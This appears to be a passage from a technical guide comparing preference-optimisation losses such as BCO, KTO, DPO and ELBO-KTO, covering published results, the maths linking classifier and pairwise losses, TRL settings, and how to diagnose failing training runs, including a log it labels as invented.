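For the 2025 version of the BCO paper, Jung and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback and Capybara, with three random seeds for each. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the preferred responses in the test set. BCO performed about as well as DPO in most cases, and its small leads on the two larger models with UltraFeedback were not significant. KTO and unshifted BCE improved on supervised fine-tuning but generally did worse than DPO.

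KTO was at a disadvantage in these runs because it trained at a tenth of its recommended learning rate. Its answers were also shorter than DPO's, and judges of this kind often favour longer answers. But in the benchmark results below, KTO also trailed DPO on AlpacaEval with a correction for length, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

### Why a classifier can match a pairwise loss

The tie between BCO and DPO is less surprising than it looks. In the split of the DPO loss by Guo and colleagues, only the term −s(y) r(x,y) depends on the preferences, where s(y) is the response's share of wins minus ½. The rest is a regulariser. BCE on split pairs divides in the same way. If a response wins a share q of its comparisons, its expected loss is

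−q log σ(r − δ) − (1 − q) log σ(δ − r) = −(q − ½)(r − δ) − ½[log σ(r − δ) + log σ(δ − r)]

Since q − ½ = s(y), the first term is again −s(y) r(x,y), plus a term in δ that cancels in the sum over wins and losses. The preferences therefore enter the classification and pairwise losses in the same way, and the two losses differ only in the regulariser. For small rewards placed evenly around δ, the classifier's regulariser is half as strong, which is why BCE doubled the reward gap in the earlier example with two responses.

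At the start of training, when every reward is zero, the two losses give each pair identical gradients. Both raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one, each with a weight of 0.5. A short run on the same pairs should therefore produce similar results.

The same reasoning applies to a separate reward model. A pairwise reward model estimates R(x,y) under the Bradley-Terry assumption, while a classifier trained on split pairs estimates how often a response wins. If the opponents are a random sample, a response's chance of winning is the average of σ(R(x,y) − R(x,y′)) over opponents y′. This average rises with R(x,y), so the classifier puts the responses in the right order, which is enough for picking the best of several samples. The gaps between rewards can change, however. If three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and each pair is compared equally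 often, they win 81%, 50% and 19% of their comparisons. The classifier's logits are then 1.42, 0 and −1.42, so the gaps between neighboring responses are 1.42 instead of 1.

The classifier can rank responses incorrectly when their opponents are not random. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B beats a much worse response, C, in 810 of 900. B has won 850 of its 1,000 comparisons (85%) and A has won 60%, so the classifier ranks B above A. A pairwise model ranks them correctly because it accounts for the opponent's strength. This matters for datasets that compare the same responses many times, but hardly at all for UltraFeedback pairs, because each prompt usually has only one pair.

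Unlike a pairwise model, a classifier trained on thumbs-up data can predict whether a response is good enough, because each of its labels refers to a single response. Its accuracy is limited by how consistently users rate responses.

### HelpSteer2, where BCO pulled ahead

On HelpSteer2, BCO had a higher win rate than DPO on all four models, while KTO did on only the two small ones. Jung and colleagues also trained two models that already followed instructions and tested them on standard benchmarks, including Arena-Hard, which measures the win rate against an early version of GPT-4.

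| Model and training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8.28 | 20.90 | 26.86 |
| with DPO | 8.17 | 25.99 | 29.50 |
| with KTO | 8.24 | 23.42 | 27.81 |
| with NCA | 8.32 | 25.63 | 29.64 |
| with BCO | 8.32 | 28.61 | 31.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8.43 | 31.43 | 47.73 |
| with DPO | 8.40 | 30.95 | 47.82 |
| with KTO | 8.30 | 28.25 | 47.76 |
| with NCA | 8.45 | 30.24 | 48.98 |
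| with BCO | 8.59 | 30.54 | 50.60 |

BCO has its clearest lead on AlpacaEval with the Llama model, where it beat DPO by 2.6 points and repeated runs varied by less than half a point. On Arena-Hard, the intervals are about 2 points either way, so BCO's and DPO's overlap on both models. On Qwen, BCO and DPO both ended slightly below the starting model on AlpacaEval. IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, had the highest AlpacaEval score on both models, but it cut Llama's Arena-Hard score to 20.39.

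The labels are a more likely cause of these results than BCO's loss. On UltraFeedback and Capybara, where BCO and DPO tied, the positive and negative labels came from the pairs and added no information. On HelpSteer2, a response was positive only if it scored 4, so the labels also indicated whether the better response was good. In the roughly 1,640 pairs where neither response scored 4, DPO raised the better response relative to the worse one, while BCO pushed both down.

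Training DPO only on the about 5,580 pairs with one response on each side of the threshold could distinguish between the two explanations. DPO would then no longer learn from comparisons between two mediocre answers. If its results matched BCO's, the threshold would account for BCO's lead.

Other differences affect the comparison. Splitting the pairs gave BCO and KTO twice as many examples as DPO, so with equal batch sizes they would have made twice as many updates. KTO also had the class weight that appears to favour the wrong class, and the learning rate for the win-rate experiment was 2 × 10⁻⁷, one twenty-fifth of KTO's recommended rate, so its low scores are poor evidence against it. Most of the prompts still had one response of each kind, unlike those in a real log.

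### Later comparisons by other groups

Haldar and colleagues had no stake in BCO, KTO or DPO, since they were proposing a fourth loss, KLDO, which estimates the KL divergence between positive and negative responses. Besides running the safety tests described earlier, they had GPT-4o compare each model's answers to ordinary requests with the KLDO model's answers. The table shows the share of comparisons each method won.

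| Model | DPO | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.9% | 52.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned | 28.6% | 46.6% | 32.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.3% | 18.8% | 12.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 46.1% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.2% | 50.1% | 53.6% |

KTO and BCO each did better than DPO on four of the five models, and KTO did better than BCO on three. The exception was Mistral-7B, where DPO had a high win rate but failed on 87.7% of adversarial prompts. That model had hardly learned to refuse, so it may well have given fuller answers to ordinary requests.

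The data may have favored the classifiers. For safe requests, the rejected response was always the same stock refusal, so the pairs contained no information about which of two real answers was better. Four of the five models also had no supervised fine-tuning, the condition under which DPO did badly in the KTO paper. The lack of fine-tuning can't be the full explanation, because DPO also came last on the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B.

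In more recent experiments on code by Nechnech and colleagues (2026), DPO and KTO with whole-program labels scored within half a point of each other on both of the harder benchmarks. The largest models in any of these comparisons, Llama-30B and Mixtral-8×7B, date from 2023, so the results may not carry over to much larger current models.

### Contradictory preferences

Ethayarajh and colleagues explain KTO's success on paired data partly by noise. They argue that people disagree, that public datasets mix the views of many raters, and that KTO handles the contradictions better in the worst case. They support this with the theorem described earlier, under which DPO's optimum can favour the minority's choice while KTO's updates always move towards the majority's. If a share p of raters prefers A to B, DPO's optimum sets the odds of A over B to

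[π_ref(A|x)/π_ref(B|x)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A to response B, and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.7. BCO can be included in the comparison because, with two responses, its δ is exactly the midpoint of their rewards.

| β | Probability of A, DPO's optimum | Probability of A, BCO's optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
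| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

At β = 1, B remains more probable than A under DPO, as the theorem states, and slightly more probable under BCO. DPO's implicit reward still matches the raters' preference for A, and A's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.39. It rises no further because a β of 1 heavily penalises moving away from the reference model. At β = 0.1, the usual setting, both methods strongly favour A.

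At β = 0.1, DPO favours B only if the reference model makes B more than 58 times as likely as A. This is a difference of 4.1 in log-probability, or 0.04 per token for responses of 100 tokens. Whole responses often differ by more than that, so the theorem's condition is not rare. Its practical importance is harder to judge, because a real prompt has an enormous number of possible responses, and the relative probability of two particular ones matters less than what the model learns about similar text.

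When most raters prefer output A to output B, KTO would eventually push the model towards always producing A rather than B, whether the majority is 51% or 99%, because it has no finite target. This is desirable if the raters who chose B made mistakes, but undesirable if they have different tastes. DPO's optimum depends on the size of the majority, so it keeps some information about how divided the raters were.

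The noise explanation remains untested, since the KTO experiments never varied the amount of noise in a dataset. It also fits the later results poorly. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that noise helps explain KTO's lead on UltraFeedback, but Jung and colleagues found that KTO did worse than DPO in most cases on the same dataset, though their learning rate was probably too low for KTO.

### Data that favours each loss

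There is little reason to give up DPO when the pairs are clean and the model has had supervised fine-tuning. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves expect DPO to do better than KTO when preferences contain little noise and few contradictions, and BCO has matched but not beaten DPO on such data. The case for DPO is stronger if the same responses appear in many comparisons against opponents of different strength, because splitting the pairs discards which opponent each response faced.

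BCO becomes more attractive when the pairs also have absolute ratings, as in HelpSteer2. It can then use tied pairs and avoid rewarding the better of two bad answers. It also suits a developer who has some pairs and a larger number of single ratings, who can split the pairs and combine everything into one training set.

In theory, KTO is the better choice when many labels are wrong, because its loss reduces the influence of examples that stay badly misclassified. The evidence for training without supervised fine-tuning first is also strongest for KTO. Its own recommended learning rate is a better starting point than DPO's.

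NCA needs several scored responses to each prompt and gains most when there are more than two. On mathematics and code, where the preferred response is often a correct solution, it did much better than DPO even with pairs. For general chat with only two responses per prompt, the results give no clear reason to prefer it.

If each prompt has only one response, DPO and NCA can't be used, which leaves BCO and KTO. The usual argument for collecting such data is that it is much more plentiful, but in the comparisons with DPO, the classifiers trained on the same responses as DPO or on fewer. A more relevant test would spend the same amount on pairs for DPO as on single ratings for the classifiers.

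## Running the training and recognising failure

BCO and KTO need little more code than ordinary fine-tuning, because each training step only compares two log-probabilities and subtracts a reference point. The harder parts are choosing a learning rate and noticing when the loss is still falling but the model is no longer improving.

### One training step

In this pseudocode, w is an example's total weight (its class weight times any density-ratio or confidence weight) and α is the rate of BCO's moving average.

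```
for each microbatch:
    s     = log π_θ(y|x), summed over the tokens of y
    s_ref = log π_ref(y|x), without gradients
    r     = β (s − s_ref)

    if BCO:
        centre = ½ (mean r of positives + mean r of negatives)
        δ      = (1 − α) δ + α centre
        ref    = δ
    if KTO:
        t      = β (log-ratio of the next example's response, given this prompt)
        ref    = max(0, mean of t)

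    treat ref as a constant
    u    = r − ref for a positive, ref − r for a negative
    loss = mean of w (−log σ(u)) for BCO, or of w (1 − σ(u)) for KTO
    backpropagate the loss and add up the gradients

after the last microbatch, update π_θ
```

Before the first update every implicit reward is zero, so with all weights at 1 the loss must be 0.693 for BCO and 0.5 for KTO. Any other value means that the trained model and the reference model differ, for example because dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) is active in one of them. This check does not detect the easy mistake of summing log-probabilities over the prompt's tokens as well as the response's, because the extra terms cancel while the models are identical and distort the rewards only later.

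### What a batch must contain

KTO needs at least two examples in each microbatch because it uses a neighbouring example's response to estimate its reference point. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, a documentation page for the open-source training library TRL, recommends at least four examples per microbatch and 16 to 128 per update. Accumulating gradients over many tiny microbatches does not improve the estimate, because KTO computes a separate estimate for each microbatch.

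TRL prepares the mismatched responses in advance and therefore reads the dataset in a fixed order. If a file lists all its positives first, most batches will contain only one class, so a developer should shuffle it before training. Pairs split into separate examples also need shuffling, because the neighbouring response used as a mismatch may be a real answer to the same prompt.

BCO computes its reference point from the average reward of each class. If a microbatch has no positives, the program can reuse the last average computed for positives.

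Some datasets contain only positive or only negative examples. Hugging Face notes that some users have trained KTO successfully on either kind, but advises a cautious learning rate when all the examples are negative. Caution makes sense there because the probability removed from bad responses could shift to any other response. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO trained on positives alone with β = 0.01 did about as well as supervised fine-tuning, averaging 29.6 over six benchmarks against 29.7.

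### Software support

TRL covers the three methods unevenly:

| Method | Where TRL provides it | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | KTO trainer | Single responses with true/false labels |
| BCO | Experimental BCO trainer | Single responses with true/false labels |
| BCO for pairs | Option in the DPO trainer | Pairs |
| NCA for pairs | Option in the DPO trainer | Pairs |

Hugging Face's *BCO Trainer* describes version 1.12 of the library, in which BCO was still experimental. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* lists only the two-response form of NCA, so a developer with four scored responses per prompt has to write the four-response loss. Neither the KTO trainer nor the BCO trainer accepts numeric scores, so the developer must first choose a threshold for converting scores into binary labels.

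Jung and colleagues ran TRL's implementations of DPO and KTO, so their KTO results don't depend on the formula in their paper that leaves β out of the reference point.

### Starting values

The published settings agree on β but differ by a factor of ten on the learning rate:

| Setting | KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues | KTO, TRL default | BCO, Jung and colleagues | BCO, TRL default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
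| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| β | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Batch size | 8 to 128 | 8 per device | Not stated | 8 per device |
| Epochs | 1 | 3 | 1 or 4 | 3 |
| Maximum tokens per example | Not stated | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,024 |

The BCO column gives the settings for UltraFeedback and Capybara. Training ran for one epoch on UltraFeedback and four on Capybara, which is about a quarter of the size. The learning rate rose over the first tenth of training and then fell linearly. For the HelpSteer2 win rates, Jung and colleagues instead trained for seven epochs at a constant learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

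The paper smooths δ with an exponential moving average but doesn't give the rate α, so a developer has to choose it. With α = 0.1, δ moves halfway to a new value in about 7 updates, and with α = 0.01 it takes about 69.

For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best for 8-billion-parameter models in every setup they tried, including LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. DPO's default at that size is 5 × 10⁻⁷. Hugging Face recommends a lower rate for KTO, typically no more than 1 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 0.1 and less for smaller β. The KTO paper supports its figure with benchmark results and Hugging Face cites none, but the paper's recommended settings cover only two model families on one dataset. Short runs at both rates take little compute and would show which works better for a particular model.

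The link between β and the learning rate is plausible because a smaller β lets the model move further before the sigmoid flattens. The factor of β in the KTO gradient hardly changes the step size, since AdamW, the usual optimiser, rescales gradients.

Ethayarajh and colleagues choose β by the state of the reference model:

| Reference model | Range of β | Recommended for Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
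| Already fine-tuned on the same data | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Most other cases | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Already aligned and performing well | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.25 (Instruct version) |

In an ablation on Zephyr-β-SFT, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the GSM8K score from 53.5 to 45.0, while lowering β to 0.01 gave a score of 54.0. BBH changed by less than 3 points in either case.

The recommended settings also involve trade-offs that do not show up on a single benchmark. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, KTO alone at β = 0.5 scored 16.6 on AlpacaEval and 20.4 on BBH. Supervised fine-tuning followed by KTO at β = 0.1 scored 13.0 on AlpacaEval and 32.4 on BBH.

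### What to log

Six quantities are enough to catch most problems:

| Quantity | How to compute it | In TRL's KTO log |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of positives | Mean of r over positives | Yes |
| Average reward of negatives | Mean of r over negatives | Yes |
| Reference point | δ, or KTO's estimate before and after the clamp | Yes, as "kl" |
| Share classified correctly | Positives with r above the reference point, negatives with r below it | No |
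| KL divergence | Mean log-ratio of responses sampled from the trained model | No |
| Response length | Mean number of tokens in the same samples | No |

Accuracy should be measured separately for each class. If 90% of the examples in a log are negative, a model that classifies every example as negative is 90% accurate overall.

TRL logs KTO's estimate from mismatched responses under the misleading name "kl". This estimate can be zero even after the model has moved far from the reference model. Sampling a few hundred responses to held-out prompts at each checkpoint gives a proper estimate of the KL divergence, as well as the response length. A judge can compare the same samples with the reference model's answers to get a win rate.

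### Both average rewards fall

In a healthy KTO run, the average reward falls for negative examples and rises or stays level for positive ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that both averages fall when the learning rate is too high, so the remedy is to restart from the reference model with a lower rate. A level average for the positive examples is not a concern if the reference model has already had supervised fine-tuning, because such a model is hard to improve on.

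A fall in rewards is harder to interpret under BCO, because its reference point falls with them. Too much total weight on the negatives can also cause a fall, so the class weights are worth checking before the learning rate. Dividing the reward by β and by the response length helps show how serious the fall is. A reward of −1 at β = 0.1 is a drop in log-probability of 10. That is about 0.03 per token for a 300-token response but 1 per token for a ten-token response, which suggests a much larger change in how the model writes.

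### KTO's reference point stays at zero

After supervised fine-tuning on the positives, a reference point of zero is normal, and the developer can fix it there. TRL also offers an unpaired version of the APO-zero loss, which does not estimate a reference point. Hugging Face recommends it when the positives are better than the model's usual output.

Without that fine-tuning, the average before the clamp helps to find the cause. If it is slightly negative, the clamp has little effect. If it is far below zero, the model has made the logged responses less likely even after unrelated prompts, and a reference point that can go negative, such as BCO's, is worth trying. If it is exactly zero at every step, the program is probably comparing the reference model with itself.

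### Training accuracy rises but the win rate does not

On the training data, the loss widens the gap between the two average rewards and raises the share of examples classified correctly, whether or not new responses improve. Hugging Face nevertheless describes a widening gap as a sign that the model is generating better responses.

Held-out labelled examples help to separate the possible causes. If the model classifies them no better than before training, it is memorising the training set, and fewer epochs or a larger β may help.

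If it classifies them better but the win rate doesn't change, the labels may depend on something other than quality. A small classifier that sees only the prompt can test this. In the earlier example with writing and coding prompts, such a classifier would be right 80% of the time, and density-ratio weights would be the remedy. A classifier that sees only the response's length would reveal a preference in the labels for long or short answers.

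The win rate may also be too noisy to show the improvement. With 200 comparisons, its standard error is about 3.5 points, so a real gain of 3 points could easily go unnoticed.

### Responses get longer

When a model's responses get longer during training, the cause is usually in the data. If the positives are longer than the negatives, the model can reduce its loss by making long responses more likely. Comparing the average lengths of the two classes is a quick way to check for this, and removing some of the longest positives and shortest negatives reduces the difference.

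Truncation is a less obvious cause. By default, TRL cuts the end off any example longer than 1,024 tokens, including the prompt. Training on a positive example that has lost its ending teaches the model to keep writing at the point of the cut, without showing it where to stop. Raising the limit or discarding the affected examples avoids this.

Alignment can shorten responses. In Jung and colleagues' HelpSteer2 experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers on Arena-Hard averaged 830 tokens before training, 762 after BCO and 707 after KTO. IPO reduced the average to 432 and lowered the model's Arena-Hard score, so a sharp drop in length is worth investigating too.

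### A few density-ratio weights dominate

If the prompt classifier separates the two classes almost perfectly, a few negatives get very large weights and most get weights near zero. When this happens, the loss jumps between batches and the effective sample size is small. Suppose a batch has 32 negatives, one with a weight of 10 and the others with a weight of 0.5. That one example has 39% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is 6.

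Hugging Face limits the estimated ratio to between 0.5 and 10 by default and trains the prompt classifier on 1,024 prompts. A lower maximum or a classifier that uses only broad topics makes single examples less dominant.

In the writing and coding example, negatives about coding should get a weight of 0.25, but the minimum of 0.5 doubles it. This leaves half of the unwanted prompt term in place for coding, −0.69 instead of −1.39. A developer whose prompts differ this much should lower the minimum.

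### An invented log of three checkpoints

The following invented log describes a KTO run on an 8-billion-parameter model with β = 0.1, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and class weights that balance the classes. The win rate compares the model with the reference model on 400 held-out prompts.

| | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward of positives | +0.10 | −0.30 | −1.20 |
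| Average reward of negatives | −0.20 | −1.10 | −2.90 |
| Reference point | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Positives classified correctly | 62% | 41% | 18% |
| Negatives classified correctly | 65% | 88% | 97% |
| KL divergence | 3 | 9 | 31 |
| Average response length | 290 | 310 | 420 |
| Win rate | 54% | 53% | 46% |

By step 600, the log-probability of a typical positive has fallen by 12, which makes that positive about 160,000 times less likely than at the start. Anyone watching only the gap between the average rewards would think the run was going well, because that gap grows from 0.3 to 1.7.

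The positives' average reward is falling even though the loss gives them more weight than the negatives. At step 600, a positive with the average reward has an upward weight of 0.18, while a negative with the average reward has a downward weight of only 0.05. The classes are also balanced, so the most likely cause is a learning rate that is too high. The developer should restart at 1 × 10⁻⁶ and check whether the positives' average reward stays level.

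The checkpoint at step 200 is not a safe fallback. Its 54% win rate on 400 prompts is only 1.6 standard errors above 50%, so it may be no better than the reference model. The growing length is a reason to check separately for truncated positives, because a lower learning rate would only delay that problem.

In a BCO run, the same average rewards would be harder to recognise as a failure, because δ would be near −2.05 and the average rewards for positive and negative examples would each be on the correct side of it.

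### Mixed Preference Optimization

Developers with paired data can also use BCO as one term in a larger loss. Mixed Preference Optimization (MPO), which the developers of the InternVL vision-language models introduced, adds a BCO term and supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response to DPO. Hugging Face gives the weights from the MPO paper:

L = 0.8 L_DPO + 0.2 L_BCO + 1.0 L_SFT

The DPO term is meant to teach the model which response is better, and the BCO term whether each response is good in itself. But when the midpoint of a pair's rewards is close to the running average reward, δ, the BCO term pushes the two rewards apart much as DPO does. It adds information about absolute quality only through pairs whose rewards are both above or both below δ.

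The supervised term has a more distinct role. In the earlier pair with rewards of −1 and −3, with β = 0.1 and δ at the midpoint, the three terms push on the log-probabilities as follows, if the supervised loss is an average over 300 tokens:

| Term | Upward push on the preferred response | Downward push on the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| BCO | 0.0054 | 0.0054 |
| Supervised | 0.0033 | 0 |

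Only the supervised term counteracts a shared fall in likelihood here, and its strength depends on the implementation. If a program sums the loss over tokens instead of averaging it, the term's push is 1.0 and overwhelms the other two terms. A developer can test whether the BCO term is worth keeping by repeating the run with its weight set to zero.

### KTO for diffusion language models

All the losses so far need the log-probability of a response, which an ordinary language model gives exactly. A diffusion language model starts from a fully masked response and fills in tokens over several passes, in no fixed order. Computing the exact log-probability would require summing over all the ways the model could arrive at the response, which is not feasible.

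*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the response's log-probability with an estimate of a lower bound on it, the ELBO. For a response of L tokens, the program masks a random number l of them, adds up the log-probabilities the model gives the masked tokens, multiplies the sum by L/l and averages the results over several random masks. If 20 of 100 tokens are masked and their log-probabilities add up to −30, the estimate from that mask is −150. The difference between the trained model's estimate and the reference model's replaces the log-ratio.

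Using the same masks for both models cancels much of the noise in the difference between their estimates. Suppose each model's estimate varies between masks with a standard deviation of 5. With 8 independent masks per model, the difference has a standard deviation of 2.5. If the models share masks and their estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation falls to 0.8.

The method, ELBO-KTO, keeps KTO's sigmoid but uses the plain average reward of the batch as its reference point, with no clamp and no mismatched responses. This is close to the combination that neither the KTO paper nor the BCO paper tried. Jindal and colleagues compared it with a reference point of zero, using LLaDA-8B-Instruct as the starting model and GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table shows win rates against the starting model:

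| β | Learning rate | Reference point 0 | Batch average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.4% | 64.7% |

The gains of 5 to 9 points are well above the judging error of about 2 points. They support letting the reference point follow the rewards, although the experiment did not test KTO's own estimate of that point. With the batch average, a fivefold change in the learning rate at β = 0.2 made no difference.

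Jindal and colleagues justify the batch average as a way to reduce noise, and prove that no other shared baseline reduces it more. But by their formula, averaging over a batch of 8 with independent masks for each example removes only an eighth of the variance. The gain more likely comes from centring the rewards where the sigmoid is steep. Their bounds on the bias also cover only the error from random masks, not the gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability. That gap can differ between the two models and so bias the estimated reward in either direction.

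On a second dataset, UltraFeedback, ELBO-KTO won 62.3% of comparisons with the starting model. Its GSM8K score rose from 79.5% to 82.8%, and its scores on four other benchmarks changed by less than a point. When Jindal and colleagues removed examples from one class and reweighted the rest to compensate, losing positives hurt much more than losing negatives. Both training sets came from preference pairs, so ELBO-KTO has not been tested on naturally unpaired feedback either.
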